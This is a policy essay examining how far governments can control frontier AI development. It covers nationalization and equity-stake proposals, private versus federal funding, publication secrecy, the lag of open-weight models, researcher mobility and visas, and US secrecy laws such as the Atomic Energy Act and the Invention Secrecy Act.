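Aschenbrenner wanted the state to take charge for national security, but most people who argued for public ownership in 2026 were more concerned with who would get the money. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders proposed a one-time tax that the largest AI companies would pay in stock, arguing that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) started from the same idea and added that if taxpayers have to rescue the industry, they should own it.

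Ownership gives the government control only if it comes with votes or management rights. The People's Policy Project (2026) liked the Sanders plan partly because voting shares would let the government steer the companies' decisions. Schneier on Security objected that owning shares could instead influence the government's own decisions, because a state that profits from a company's growth has a reason to relax regulations, hold back competitors and encourage people to use AI where it does not belong.

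In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) suggested putting the government's shares in a separate public fund, with votes capped or suspended and no power over what the models produce. This would ease the conflict of interest, but the government would give up most of the control that comes with ownership. It would share in the profits and still need laws, contracts or chip controls to stop or direct the work.

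In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) went further, proposing that the two companies become public agencies if investors abandon them. Research would move into something like the national laboratories, and local or regional bodies would run the data centres like water or electricity utilities. They noted that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories. Their plan would give the state full control, but only over companies that had already failed commercially.

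Opponents of nationalization fear that the state would abuse this control. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, warned that America could beat China in AI and still end up with a Chinese-style social credit system (Fortune, 2026). Greg Lukianoff, who runs a free-speech organisation, warned in a remark quoted by the R Street Institute that a government monopoly on advanced AI could censor knowledge and also distort how it is produced.

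A more practical objection is that a takeover would drive out the people who make the companies valuable. The Cairo Review argued that a nationalized laboratory in China might lose its best researchers and fall behind, even with privileged access to state-controlled chips. The argument probably applies at least as strongly in the United States, where the government has less power to compel people to stay. AI staff have also resisted government work before, and Google dropped a Pentagon contract called Project Maven after its employees protested.

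Schneier and Sanders answered that researchers unhappy with civil-service pay can go elsewhere, if any private laboratory can still afford them. That answer is reasonable after a crash, when few companies would be hiring at the old salaries, but much weaker during a boom, which is when Aschenbrenner's project would begin. He expected researchers to have less freedom to leave, and the soft-nationalization list includes travel limits and even conscription. Such measures could keep people in the country or in their jobs, but would not necessarily get their best work. The state would also have trouble recruiting the next group of researchers.

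### Where the three approaches conflict

Each approach gives a government power over different people. The US government has used its power over chips mainly against foreign rivals, through the export controls it introduced in 2022. Sastry and colleagues also describe domestic uses, but most of those remain proposals. Soft nationalization gives the government power over companies within American jurisdiction, but little over a Chinese developer that needs nothing from the United States. A state project would take control from the companies' managers, but it would not stop a foreign rival either. Aschenbrenner hoped it would get ahead of China and then enforce a ban on other countries' superintelligence projects.

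The sharpest disagreement is over what would make America lose its lead. The soft-nationalization proponents thought a government takeover would do so by removing competition between companies, while Aschenbrenner thought China would steal the companies' work if the government left them alone. His case would be much stronger if a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model from a company that had followed strict government security rules. If companies under such rules kept their models safe for years, there would be little reason to merge them.

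Tightening control in one place can also weaken it elsewhere. Denying China chips encourages it to build a supply chain that Washington cannot interrupt. As The Cairo Review warns, tight control over American releases makes open models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive because customers do not have to worry that Washington will cut off access.

None of the approaches can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Aschenbrenner was not very worried about this in 2024, because he expected open models to lag a couple of years behind the leaders. In August 2026, Schneier and Sanders put the lag of open-source and Chinese competitors at only a few months. If they are right, a government that controlled every leading American company would have only a few months before almost anyone with enough chips could run a model with similar capabilities.

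## Whether private money puts the research beyond the state

Private money has clearly weakened the government's power to direct research by paying for it. Its effect on other forms of government control is less clear, because a company with all the money it wants can still need a grid connection, a building permit or help against foreign spies.

### The size of the gap

Investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies in 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. That was 2.6 times the total for 2024 and 23 times the $12.4 billion that went into Chinese companies. The Chinese figure omits government guidance funds, state-run investment funds that put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

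The largest technology companies spend even more on buildings and equipment. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to make about $725 billion in capital investments in 2026, up from $410 billion the year before, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026). The federal government awarded about $5.9 billion in AI-related grants and contracts in 2024, the latest year in Stanford HAI's count.

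| Measure | Amount | Limits of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Private investment in US AI companies, 2025 | $285.9 billion | Omits what large companies spend from their own profits and borrowing; includes robots, self-driving cars and other AI far from the frontier |
| Planned capital spending by the four companies, 2026 | About $725 billion | Includes foreign sites and equipment unrelated to AI |
| Federal AI grants and contracts, 2024 | About $5.9 billion | Omits work in the government's own laboratories and probably most classified work |

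Stanford HAI compares the $285.9 billion with the $20.4 billion that the federal government awarded between 2013 and 2024, which sets one year of private money against twelve years of public money. A fairer comparison uses 2024 for both, when private investment was about $110 billion, or roughly 19 times federal awards. Segal's ratio was 33 to one because his federal total covered only nondefense research. The gap has almost certainly widened since 2024, because private investment grew by 160% in 2025, whereas federal awards had grown by about 20% in 2024. If they grew by another 20% in 2025, the ratio was about 41 to one.

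Even this overstates the government's role in frontier research. The Department of Health and Human Services and the National Science Foundation awarded nearly 80% of the grant money in 2024, and the median grant since 2013 was $304,000. Grants of that size fund many academic projects but are too small to pay for training a frontier model.

Companies also build nearly all the leading models. Stanford HAI reports that of the 95 notable models the research group Epoch AI identified for 2025, companies made 87, companies and universities together made five, and a university alone made one. The remaining two fall under "other", and there is no category for governments. Epoch chooses the models by hand and classifies them by who built them, so a company that received state money still counts as industry.

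### Why private capital was enough

Buchanan and Collins credited early paying customers and existing cloud computing. It also helped that investors could see what each model did before they paid for the next. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a set of proposals for governing frontier AI, puts the training run for OpenAI's GPT-2 at $50,000, for GPT-3 at $2.1 million and for GPT-4 at $41 million, so each new run cost roughly 20 to 40 times as much as the one before. The Army, by contrast, had to spend most of the Manhattan Project's money before anyone knew whether a bomb would work.

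On the same estimates, buying the cluster of chips used for a training run costs something like ten times as much as the run itself, since the owner can use the cluster for many runs. AI companies mostly avoided that expense by renting. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on compute in 2025 and Anthropic about $7 billion, and Stanford HAI notes that such spending largely goes on rented cloud capacity. The cloud companies could afford to build clusters because they already had large, profitable businesses.

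Universities had neither the customers nor the money. In 2017 Google spent less than $1,000 to train the first transformer, the design behind most current language models. By 2023 it was spending almost $200 million on one model, Gemini Ultra. Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024) compares the cost of building one such model to a university's annual operating budget.

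By early 2026 OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $25 billion and Anthropic's about $19 billion, according to Stanford HAI. Federal AI contracts with all suppliers totalled about $810 million in 2024, less than 2% of the two companies' combined revenue. The figures cover different years, but no plausible adjustment would make the government as important a customer to these companies as NASA was to Grumman.

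Revenue hasn't covered costs, however. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026. Anthropic was doing better. Its annualised revenue was nearly $47 billion in May, and it was approaching its first profitable quarter. Private capital has been enough partly because investors will fund years of losses in the hope of much larger revenue later, and they could change their minds.

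### What would bring the state back as a funder

*Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?*, a RAND paper by Parker, Miller and Levaunt (2025), sorts possible futures for AI by who pays to train the models. It describes a disagreement over whether the private sector can raise whatever the work requires or whether governments would have to pool national or even global resources to get the largest benefits. The answer depends mainly on how fast costs rise and how long investors stay willing to pay.

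Costs alone probably won't force companies to ask for public money this decade. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that the cost of a frontier training run was growing 2.4-fold a year and would pass $1 billion by 2027. If that trend continued, a run would cost $10 billion around 2030 and $100 billion around 2032. The four big technology companies planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, so they could easily afford a $10 billion run. They might not be able to afford a $100 billion run, because the cluster would cost $1 trillion if it still cost ten times as much as the run. The paper named only large companies and government institutions as having the money to work at the frontier, so companies that needed more would have few sources besides government.

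If investors lost confidence, the state could step in much sooner. If a leading developer ran out of money, the government could attach conditions to a rescue, as it did with General Motors. But a rescue can also reduce the government's control. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) warns that if one AI provider becomes too big to fail, the government may be less able to protect national security. A threat to cut off such a company is hard to believe when the government would suffer too. CNAS also thinks that circular financing deals, in which AI companies and their suppliers fund one another, may concentrate the market further.

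The state might also pay for something that companies don't want to build, or won't build on terms it can accept. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a partnership between companies and allied governments, led by the United States, to develop frontier AI. The forecasters consulted for *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* gave a 9% chance to a project run through a single private contractor, much as DuPont ran Hanford. Their estimate for all government-led projects was 34%, with a 90% confidence interval of 11% to 61%, so they were far from ruling out a return of public money. If such a project succeeded, they thought military or intelligence control (46%) almost as likely as control by a civilian department.

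### What companies still need from governments

AI data centres had 29.6 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025, which Stanford HAI compares to New York State's peak demand. A company with enough money can pay for a power station, but it needs official approval to build one and usually a connection to a regulated grid. Buchanan and Collins think American companies will feel pressure to move development abroad if the United States doesn't build more energy capacity. They also think AI companies, which have shown they will pay extra for clean power, could help finance geothermal and nuclear plants.

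Companies need power and land, so officials can set conditions for access to them. In January 2025 President Biden ordered the Departments of Defense, Energy and the Interior to lease federal land for frontier data centres. In return, companies would have to buy clean energy and meet cybersecurity and labour standards. President Trump revoked the order that July and issued his own to speed up data-centre construction. CNAS still recommends writing basic AI safety and security conditions into infrastructure approvals. A government that did so could influence how a company trains and guards its models without funding any research.

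This power has limits. Federal, state and local authorities share it and have different aims. Some state and local governments are fighting new data centres, while Montana passed a law in 2025 that protects the right to own and use computing resources for lawful AI work. A county that refuses a data centre can delay a company but cannot control what it trains elsewhere. The company can also go abroad. OpenAI has partnerships under its Stargate data-centre programme in the United Arab Emirates, Norway, India and several other countries. Officials also have most of their bargaining power before construction. Once a data centre is running, they would need a continuing legal power, such as a licence they could withdraw.

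Government protection against espionage is different because companies can decline it unless the law requires them to accept it. A company can hire guards and security engineers, but only a government can share its own classified intelligence about an attack or grant official security clearances. Aschenbrenner expected this help to come with strict conditions. A company might decline it because it thinks its own security is good enough or doesn't want inspectors in the building.

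Contracts give the government limited influence over the largest developers. CNAS argues that government and business customers tend to be more cautious than consumers, and that governments should use their purchases to create demand for safe and secure AI. That could work well on a small supplier that depends on federal contracts. A developer with tens of billions of dollars in commercial sales can more easily refuse the terms, which made the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic an important test. The government has even less influence as a buyer when a company keeps a model for its own use, because there is no product to refuse to buy.

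CNAS supports the private-money argument more broadly, noting that companies have led AI development even while researchers were still discovering the dangers. Commercial incentives therefore decide what gets built first. A permit or a contract condition can change some of those decisions, but a government that relies on them is usually reacting to plans companies have already made.

### Government shareholdings

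The US government has also recently tried taking shares in companies. In August 2025 it took 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. Intel said the money came from federal awards it was already due to receive. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimated in 2026 that the Trump administration held stakes in roughly 20 companies, Lichtenberg reports.

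Two proposals in the summer of 2026 would have extended this to AI developers.

| | How the government gets shares | Control that comes with them | Stage last reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 10%, for $8.9 billion | No board seat | Completed in August 2025 |
| OpenAI's proposal | Leading AI companies each give 5% | None specified; modelled on a fund that invests and pays dividends | Early talks in July 2026 |
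| Sanders's bill | One-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares | Voting rights and board seats | Bill announced in June 2026 |

At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 5% stake would be worth $42.6 billion. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's executives had in mind something like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests Alaska's oil wealth. The scheme might need an act of Congress, and it was unclear whether other AI companies would agree. Senator Sanders's fund would take a far larger share and pay dividends to ordinary Americans.

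The main argument for both plans is that the public should share in the gains from a technology that may threaten its jobs. President Trump, who said in June that the government might take such stakes, called the idea a partnership. Lichtenberg objects that a stake in companies losing billions of dollars a year looks more like a bailout than a sovereign wealth fund. That is a good argument against buying shares, but a weaker one against these plans, because the companies would hand over the shares for free. The harder problem is the conflict of interest that Schneier described, which would probably grow with the size of the holding.

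The two plans would give the government very different amounts of control. A 5% stake in a dividend fund would leave OpenAI's managers in charge of the research. Half the shares, with voting rights, could give the public fund real power over the largest companies and would come close to hard nationalization. The government's stake in Intel is more like the first plan, because the government has promised to vote with the board and so can't use its shares to overrule it.

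OpenAI's motives for offering the stake are unclear. *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) describes the offer as an attempt to ease political pressure. But it also cites a CNBC report that Altman first pitched the idea to the administration in early 2025, well before the government intervened in model releases in the summer of 2026. Altman may have thought that the government would be friendlier to OpenAI if it shared in the company's success. If so, the stake might give OpenAI more influence over the government than it gives the government over OpenAI.

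### Public computers and foreign state money

A government can also build its own computing capacity. According to Stanford HAI, Europe and Central Asia had 44 public or public-private AI supercomputers by 2025, up from three in 2018, while North America had 41 and China had 85. A joint European programme accounts for much of the European growth. The United States has the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power, and in November 2025 President Trump put the Department of Energy in charge of the Genesis Mission, an effort to speed up scientific discovery with AI. However, these counts don't reflect the size of each machine, and private owners still hold most of the world's large-scale AI computing capacity.

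Public budgets for national language models are smaller still. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) lists $200 million in Brazil for models and the infrastructure behind them, $52 million in Singapore, €13.5 million in the Netherlands and 120 million baht, a few million dollars, in Thailand. Brazil's total is about what Google spent on Gemini Ultra in 2023. Such projects can serve languages that companies neglect. They can also give a government staff who understand the technology, which would help it inspect private models, but they give it no power to stop anyone else's work.

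Some "private" AI money also comes from governments, often foreign ones. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, joined OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle in founding Stargate, which plans to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion in American data centres by 2029. Anthropic named sovereign funds from Qatar and Singapore among the investors in the $13 billion round it announced in September 2025. Such rounds count as private investment, so the $285.9 billion total for 2025 probably includes a good deal of state money.

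These investors have far less control than NASA had over Apollo, because each is a minority shareholder among many. An investor could gain more influence if a developer came to rely on it for its next funding round or for a large share of its computing power. The American government can also keep a company from taking some foreign money, even when it provides none itself. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, made up of federal agencies, reviews foreign investments in companies with sensitive technology, and the president can block a deal or order the investor to sell.

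### Has dependence changed what a company did?

The Intel deal is the clearest example so far of a technology company giving something up because it needed government money. Intel handed over a tenth of its shares to receive federal awards it was waiting for. But Intel makes chips and was short of cash, and the agreement left research decisions to its managers. The administration used its U.S. Steel stake to keep a plant open, which is better evidence that ownership can change a company's conduct, but steelmaking has little in common with frontier AI.

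The evidence about AI developers is thinner. OpenAI's offer of shares suggests that the company values goodwill in Washington, but the offer included nothing that would change what OpenAI trains. Anthropic shut off access to its most advanced models in June 2026 to comply with a government export-control directive. That shows private funding doesn't protect a company from the law, but it reveals little about whether companies will yield to get permits, power or contracts.

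A better test would be a case in which a developer agreed to delay a training run or let inspectors in to get federal land or a grid connection. The case would prove nothing if the company would have done the same anyway, so internal documents or a public dispute showing that the condition changed its plans would be valuable evidence. The private-money argument would be much stronger if a developer refused such a condition, lost the land or the contract, and stayed at the frontier.

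## Whether frontier research is still published, and whether the talent market keeps it open

A government with power over land, electricity and contracts could not restrict a training method that anyone can read in a conference paper. Those who argue from open publication expect such papers to keep appearing because the best researchers want to publish and can choose their employer. Long before the AI boom, economists studied how biologists trade pay against the freedom to publish, and their results suggest that a company can often pay researchers enough to give up publishing.

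### What it costs to forbid publishing

Publishing gives scientists credit from their peers and a record to show future employers. A company that forbids it has to offer something else, usually money, or lose some of the people it wants.

The size of this trade-off is hard to measure because the most able scientists tend to get both better pay and more freedom, so comparing different people can hide the pay they give up to publish. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern held ability constant by studying postdoctoral biologists with several job offers each and comparing the offers made to the same person. Offers with more scientific freedom came with lower wages, even among jobs outside universities. The result depended critically on comparing each person's own offers.

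An average like this can hide large differences between people. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists what salary they would need from otherwise similar firms that differed in how much they let scientists publish. Some would give up publishing for no extra pay, and some even saw publishing as a burden. More able scientists wanted more money to give it up because they cared more about it. According to the paper's abstract, people who valued publications mainly for their use in the job market wanted less compensation than people who hoped to advance knowledge.

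Sauermann and Roach concluded that a firm could keep its results secret cheaply by hiring people who don't care about publishing, but would probably end up with a less able workforce. They thought firms were unlikely to recruit top scientists without letting them publish. If that holds for AI, the talent market should keep frontier research open.

In the 2010s AI companies acted as if they had to publish research to attract talent. Sutskever defended OpenAI's openness partly as a recruitment tool, and even the secretive Apple announced in December 2016 that its AI researchers could start publishing. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* reports that industry hired nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004, while the share in the life sciences stayed between roughly 30% and 40%. Pay and computing power must explain much of the difference, so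 the figures don't measure how much the freedom to publish contributed.

The leading companies became more secretive after 2023 and still attracted researchers, which is a better test of whether the talent market keeps research open. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) judges that the companies with the most compute probably have the best talent. It estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior research scientists around $350,000 a year, about twice what DeepSeek pays after adjusting for purchasing power. This gap is consistent with Stern's result, since DeepSeek publishes much more about its methods. But American companies also have more money and face more competition for staff, so they would probably pay more than DeepSeek even if they published everything.

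A closed laboratory can offer researchers compute as well as money. Testing whether an idea works at full scale takes a great deal of compute, and few employers can supply it. Someone who would have refused a job at a secretive pharmaceutical company in 2004 might accept one at a secretive AI company because the experiments are impossible elsewhere. Comparing job offers from open and closed laboratories to the same AI researchers, as Stern did with biologists, would show how much of their pay compensates them for not publishing.

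### What companies stopped publishing

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave the model's test results but withheld its size, hardware, training compute, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Google had been more open in 2017, when its researchers published the transformer design on which OpenAI later built ChatGPT. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of papers and was delaying publication of "strategic" work on generative AI by six months.

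Counts of conference papers show a milder change. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and found that the share of empirical papers with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021, then fell notably. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of papers with industry funding rose from less than 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020. That share has since dropped by 14%, presumably relative to its peak, which would leave it between 9% and 10%.

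Companies still publish a lot, and their recent papers document their methods more thoroughly than those of a decade ago. But the number of papers doesn't show how important their results are. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* suggests that the remaining industry papers may be essentially academic research by people with academic backgrounds. If so, the number of papers could hold fairly steady even as companies stop publishing commercially important results.

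*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about how they build their main model and what happens after its release. The average was 40 out of 100, a significant fall from the year before, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). The team had changed some of its questions and added companies, so the fall probably overstates how much any one company's behaviour changed. xAI and Midjourney scored 14, and Stanford HAI notes that they share no information about their training data.

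The Index is a broad measure, and a company can lose points for not disclosing its electricity use, which would be little help to a rival. The "upstream" scores, which cover the data, compute and methods behind a model, are more relevant. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies selling mainly to other businesses averaged around five times as many upstream points as the other nine. Business customers apparently want to know what they are buying. The leading general-purpose developers also sell to consumers, and seem to be under less pressure to explain how they trained their models.

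Leading companies still publish safety research, test results and some individual methods. DeepSeek has described a more efficient form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates words to one another, and a new way to train models by trial and error. Several companies, many of them Chinese, also release model weights, but these don't reveal the data or steps that produced them.

The leading companies mostly keep the full recipe to themselves: the mixture of training data, the order of the training stages, and the techniques that get the same performance from less compute. They also have little reason to publish their failures, which may be just as valuable. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. A list of ideas that had already failed at OpenAI would save them a lot of that experimental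 compute.

Open weights have also become less dependable. In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". Meta was then the leading American company releasing open-weight models, which it called Llama. It released Llama 4 with open weights in April 2025. But the successor to Llama 4, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 without public weights, and Epoch AI lists it as available only through an API, which connects users to software running on the company's own computers. At about the time of the launch, Meta reportedly still planned to offer open versions of its new models eventually.

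Other companies have changed course too. Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases, while Baidu opened its ERNIE 4.5 model after DeepSeek's success with open weights. Companies can reverse these decisions with their next model, so a government cannot count on them to stay open or to stay closed.

### How methods get out anyway

Researchers who are not allowed to publish can still spread what they know by changing jobs. Brookings points out that much of the know-how for training large models has never been written down. A researcher who moves to a rival may therefore bring more than a published paper would have contained. California, where several of the leading companies have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law still forbids employees to take files, but it is much harder to prove that they used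 what they remember about which experiments to skip.

Epoch AI also mentions gossip between researchers and independent rediscovery. When a company releases a product, rivals learn that something is possible and can work towards it with much less fear of wasting money. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model trained to work through problems at length before answering, several laboratories built their own reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

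Both examples show that secrecy may offer little protection once a product is released, though they don't show that copying is free. Copying also helps the leaders, since researchers also move from small laboratories to large ones, and large companies read the papers and study the open models of their poorer rivals. Epoch AI doubts that copied methods could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

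Training on another model's outputs, known as distillation, is probably more useful to a follower. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from Claude, and that about 4 billion are enough to distil the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller one. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

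A company can block this channel, and some of the others, by never releasing its best model. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews about models that can do AI research. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. Participants also named pressures against secrecy, such as the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting. If those who expected companies to keep the models internal are right, rivals may learn about future advances later than they learned about o1.

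### How long a secret lasts

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long a technical lead lasts. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag at four months, using its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. To measure the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better.

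"Not significantly better" is a standard generous to open models. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher, the average lag rises to six months.

The lag is often longer for particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for hacking and other cyber skills as of October 2026. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that a separate comparison by AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months in cyber skills.

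| Measured by | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Cyber, 2026 | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 |

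The trend is unclear, since Epoch's general lag grew slightly while AISI's cyber lag shrank. The general figures are probably too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers optimise more aggressively for the public ones. *How far behind are open models* argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch also has to leave out models that companies never release, which may be the most capable.

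None of these figures directly measures how long a method stays secret. A rival may match a model in another way without learning how the original worked, so the method stays secret but is worth much less. Or the rival may learn the method at once but need months to use it. Epoch AI supposes that a follower's training run might take three months. If the follower is four months behind, that would leave about one month to find out what the leader did, although rivals have usually started on similar ideas before the leader's release.

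A company's lead also includes the time before release. OpenAI spent six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before the public could use it. With a similar delay today, a method would be about ten months old by the time an open model matched the results. That lead would be worth a great deal to a company, but it is much shorter than the four-year American monopoly on the atomic bomb.

A government might still find a few months useful. AISI describes the cyber lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Epoch AI found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that open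 models have become much more useful in practice. It says that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune.

### Secrecy can help the state

If the most valuable methods no longer appear in papers, the simple form of the argument from open publication is out of date. The companies' secrecy also makes some kinds of government control easier. An order to one laboratory achieves little when the others can carry on with the same published methods. But if a few American companies hold the best methods, officials know whom to approach, and an order to those companies would cover most of the unpublished knowledge at the frontier until rivals caught up. Companies that already keep their methods secret for profit would also have less to change if the government ordered them to do so,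 though American law limits how far the state can suppress research that someone wants to publish.

Officials could once follow the field by reading its papers, but now they depend on what companies choose to tell them or what the law makes companies report. Stanford HAI concludes that disclosure depends mainly on each company's priorities. One participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* called internal-only use of advanced models "a big risk factor" because outsiders would have less information. A government may therefore have the power to halt a dangerous project without knowing that the project exists.

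Company secrecy is also weaker than state secrecy. Buchanan and Collins think AI companies' methods for saving compute are probably far less well defended than the core secrets of the atomic and space ages, because the government has played so little part in developing them. These methods would be especially valuable to China, which is short of chips. In March 2024 the Justice Department indicted a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, for allegedly passing the company's chip designs to China. Foreign intelligence services can therefore obtain company secrets that American officials and academics cannot see.

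### Researchers against the state

Researchers who could once insist on publishing might also be able to refuse government work. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter protesting against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and some resigned. The protest led Google to drop the project, but the Pentagon continued it with other companies.

Staff have the most power when they are hard to replace and have somewhere else to go. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and Altman was back within days. Microsoft had offered them jobs, which made the threat believable. But that dispute was with one company's board. If the US government imposed the same conditions on every American laboratory, researchers could not avoid them by moving to an American competitor, and would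 have to go abroad or leave the field.

Letters without a threat to stop work have achieved less. In March 2023 thousands of people, including prominent AI researchers, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and asking governments to impose one if the companies refused. The companies did not pause, and no government made them. The signatories wanted more state control over AI, so researchers do not always use their influence against the government.

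Researchers' bargaining power also depends on what the state wants. To get a new weapon or a better model, a government needs skilled people to cooperate, and they can resign or work badly. It doesn't need their help to halt a training run. Refusals to cooperate are therefore much better evidence that a state would struggle to direct frontier research than that the state could not stop it.

### Visas

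Many of these researchers also need the government's permission to stay in the country. Buchanan and Collins cite a Georgetown University study of AI research from 2010 to 2021, which found that 70% of the top researchers based in the United States were born abroad. Before President Trump's second term, about 70% of students in American graduate AI programmes also came from other countries. Some of the researchers have since become citizens or permanent residents, so the share who need a visa must be below 70%. But the government still has power over many researchers whose salaries it doesn't pay, because it can refuse to renew their visas.

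Washington has used this power mostly on immigration in general. In September 2025 the administration announced a $100,000 fee on applications for H-1B visas, the type most common among highly skilled immigrants. The fee is less than a third of what a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic earns in a year, so those companies can afford it. Universities and small firms would find it much harder to pay, so the fee could push more foreign talent into the few companies that publish least.

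Using visas to pressure particular researchers would be riskier. Anyone the government excluded from an American laboratory would keep what they had learned there. Buchanan and Collins warn that some of today's students may go to China, which is trying to recruit AI experts. Epoch AI notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions have tended to stay so far. If fear of losing their visas made more of them leave, the United States would lose their work and China would gain know-how that American companies had not published.

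## What the law lets a government do about published research and model weights

A company can stop publishing whenever it likes, but a government needs a legal power to keep someone else's method secret. In the United States, that power is strongest for nuclear weapons and weakest when a researcher with no government ties wants to publish a paper about almost anything else.

### Information that is secret from creation

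Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a class of information called Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists until an official decides to release it, whoever produced it. Most other government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Section 11 of the Act defines Restricted Data as all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing the nuclear material they need, and on using that material to generate energy. On the government's reading, a physicist with no clearance or public funding who worked out a bomb design at home would be holding Restricted Data and could go to prison for passing it on.

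The government tested that reading in 1979 against The Progressive, a small political magazine in Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from public documents, interviews and visits to weapons plants. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, blocked the magazine from publishing his article. The Supreme Court had refused to block the Pentagon Papers eight years earlier, but Warren thought this case was different because Congress had expressly allowed injunctions in the Atomic Energy Act, and because the article might help another country build a hydrogen bomb sooner.

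The injunction lasted about six months. In September, while the magazine's appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from an amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case and the magazine ran the article. No appeals court decided whether Congress can make privately produced information secret from the moment it is created. Warren's ruling shows that a judge may stop a publication when a statute allows it and the danger is extreme. But it came from one trial judge and concerned the most destructive weapon ever built, so it would be a weak precedent for suppressing a paper on training language models.

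The Act doesn't cover AI as such. It might apply to a model that could reproduce a weapon design, but only because of the information about bombs it contained. Congress would have to pass a new law to give officials the same power over training methods.

### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers every field of technology, but only people who apply for a patent can be placed under a secrecy order. If a defence agency decides that publishing an invention would harm national security, the Commissioner of Patents must order the inventor to keep it secret and must withhold the patent. An order normally lasts a year, and the agency can keep renewing it. The inventor can claim compensation, but risks up to two years in prison for disclosing the invention. More than 5,000 orders have been in force in recent years, including some on inventions made without government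 funding.

In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order covering an encryption device he had designed. He and his university protested publicly, and the government lifted the order within a few months.

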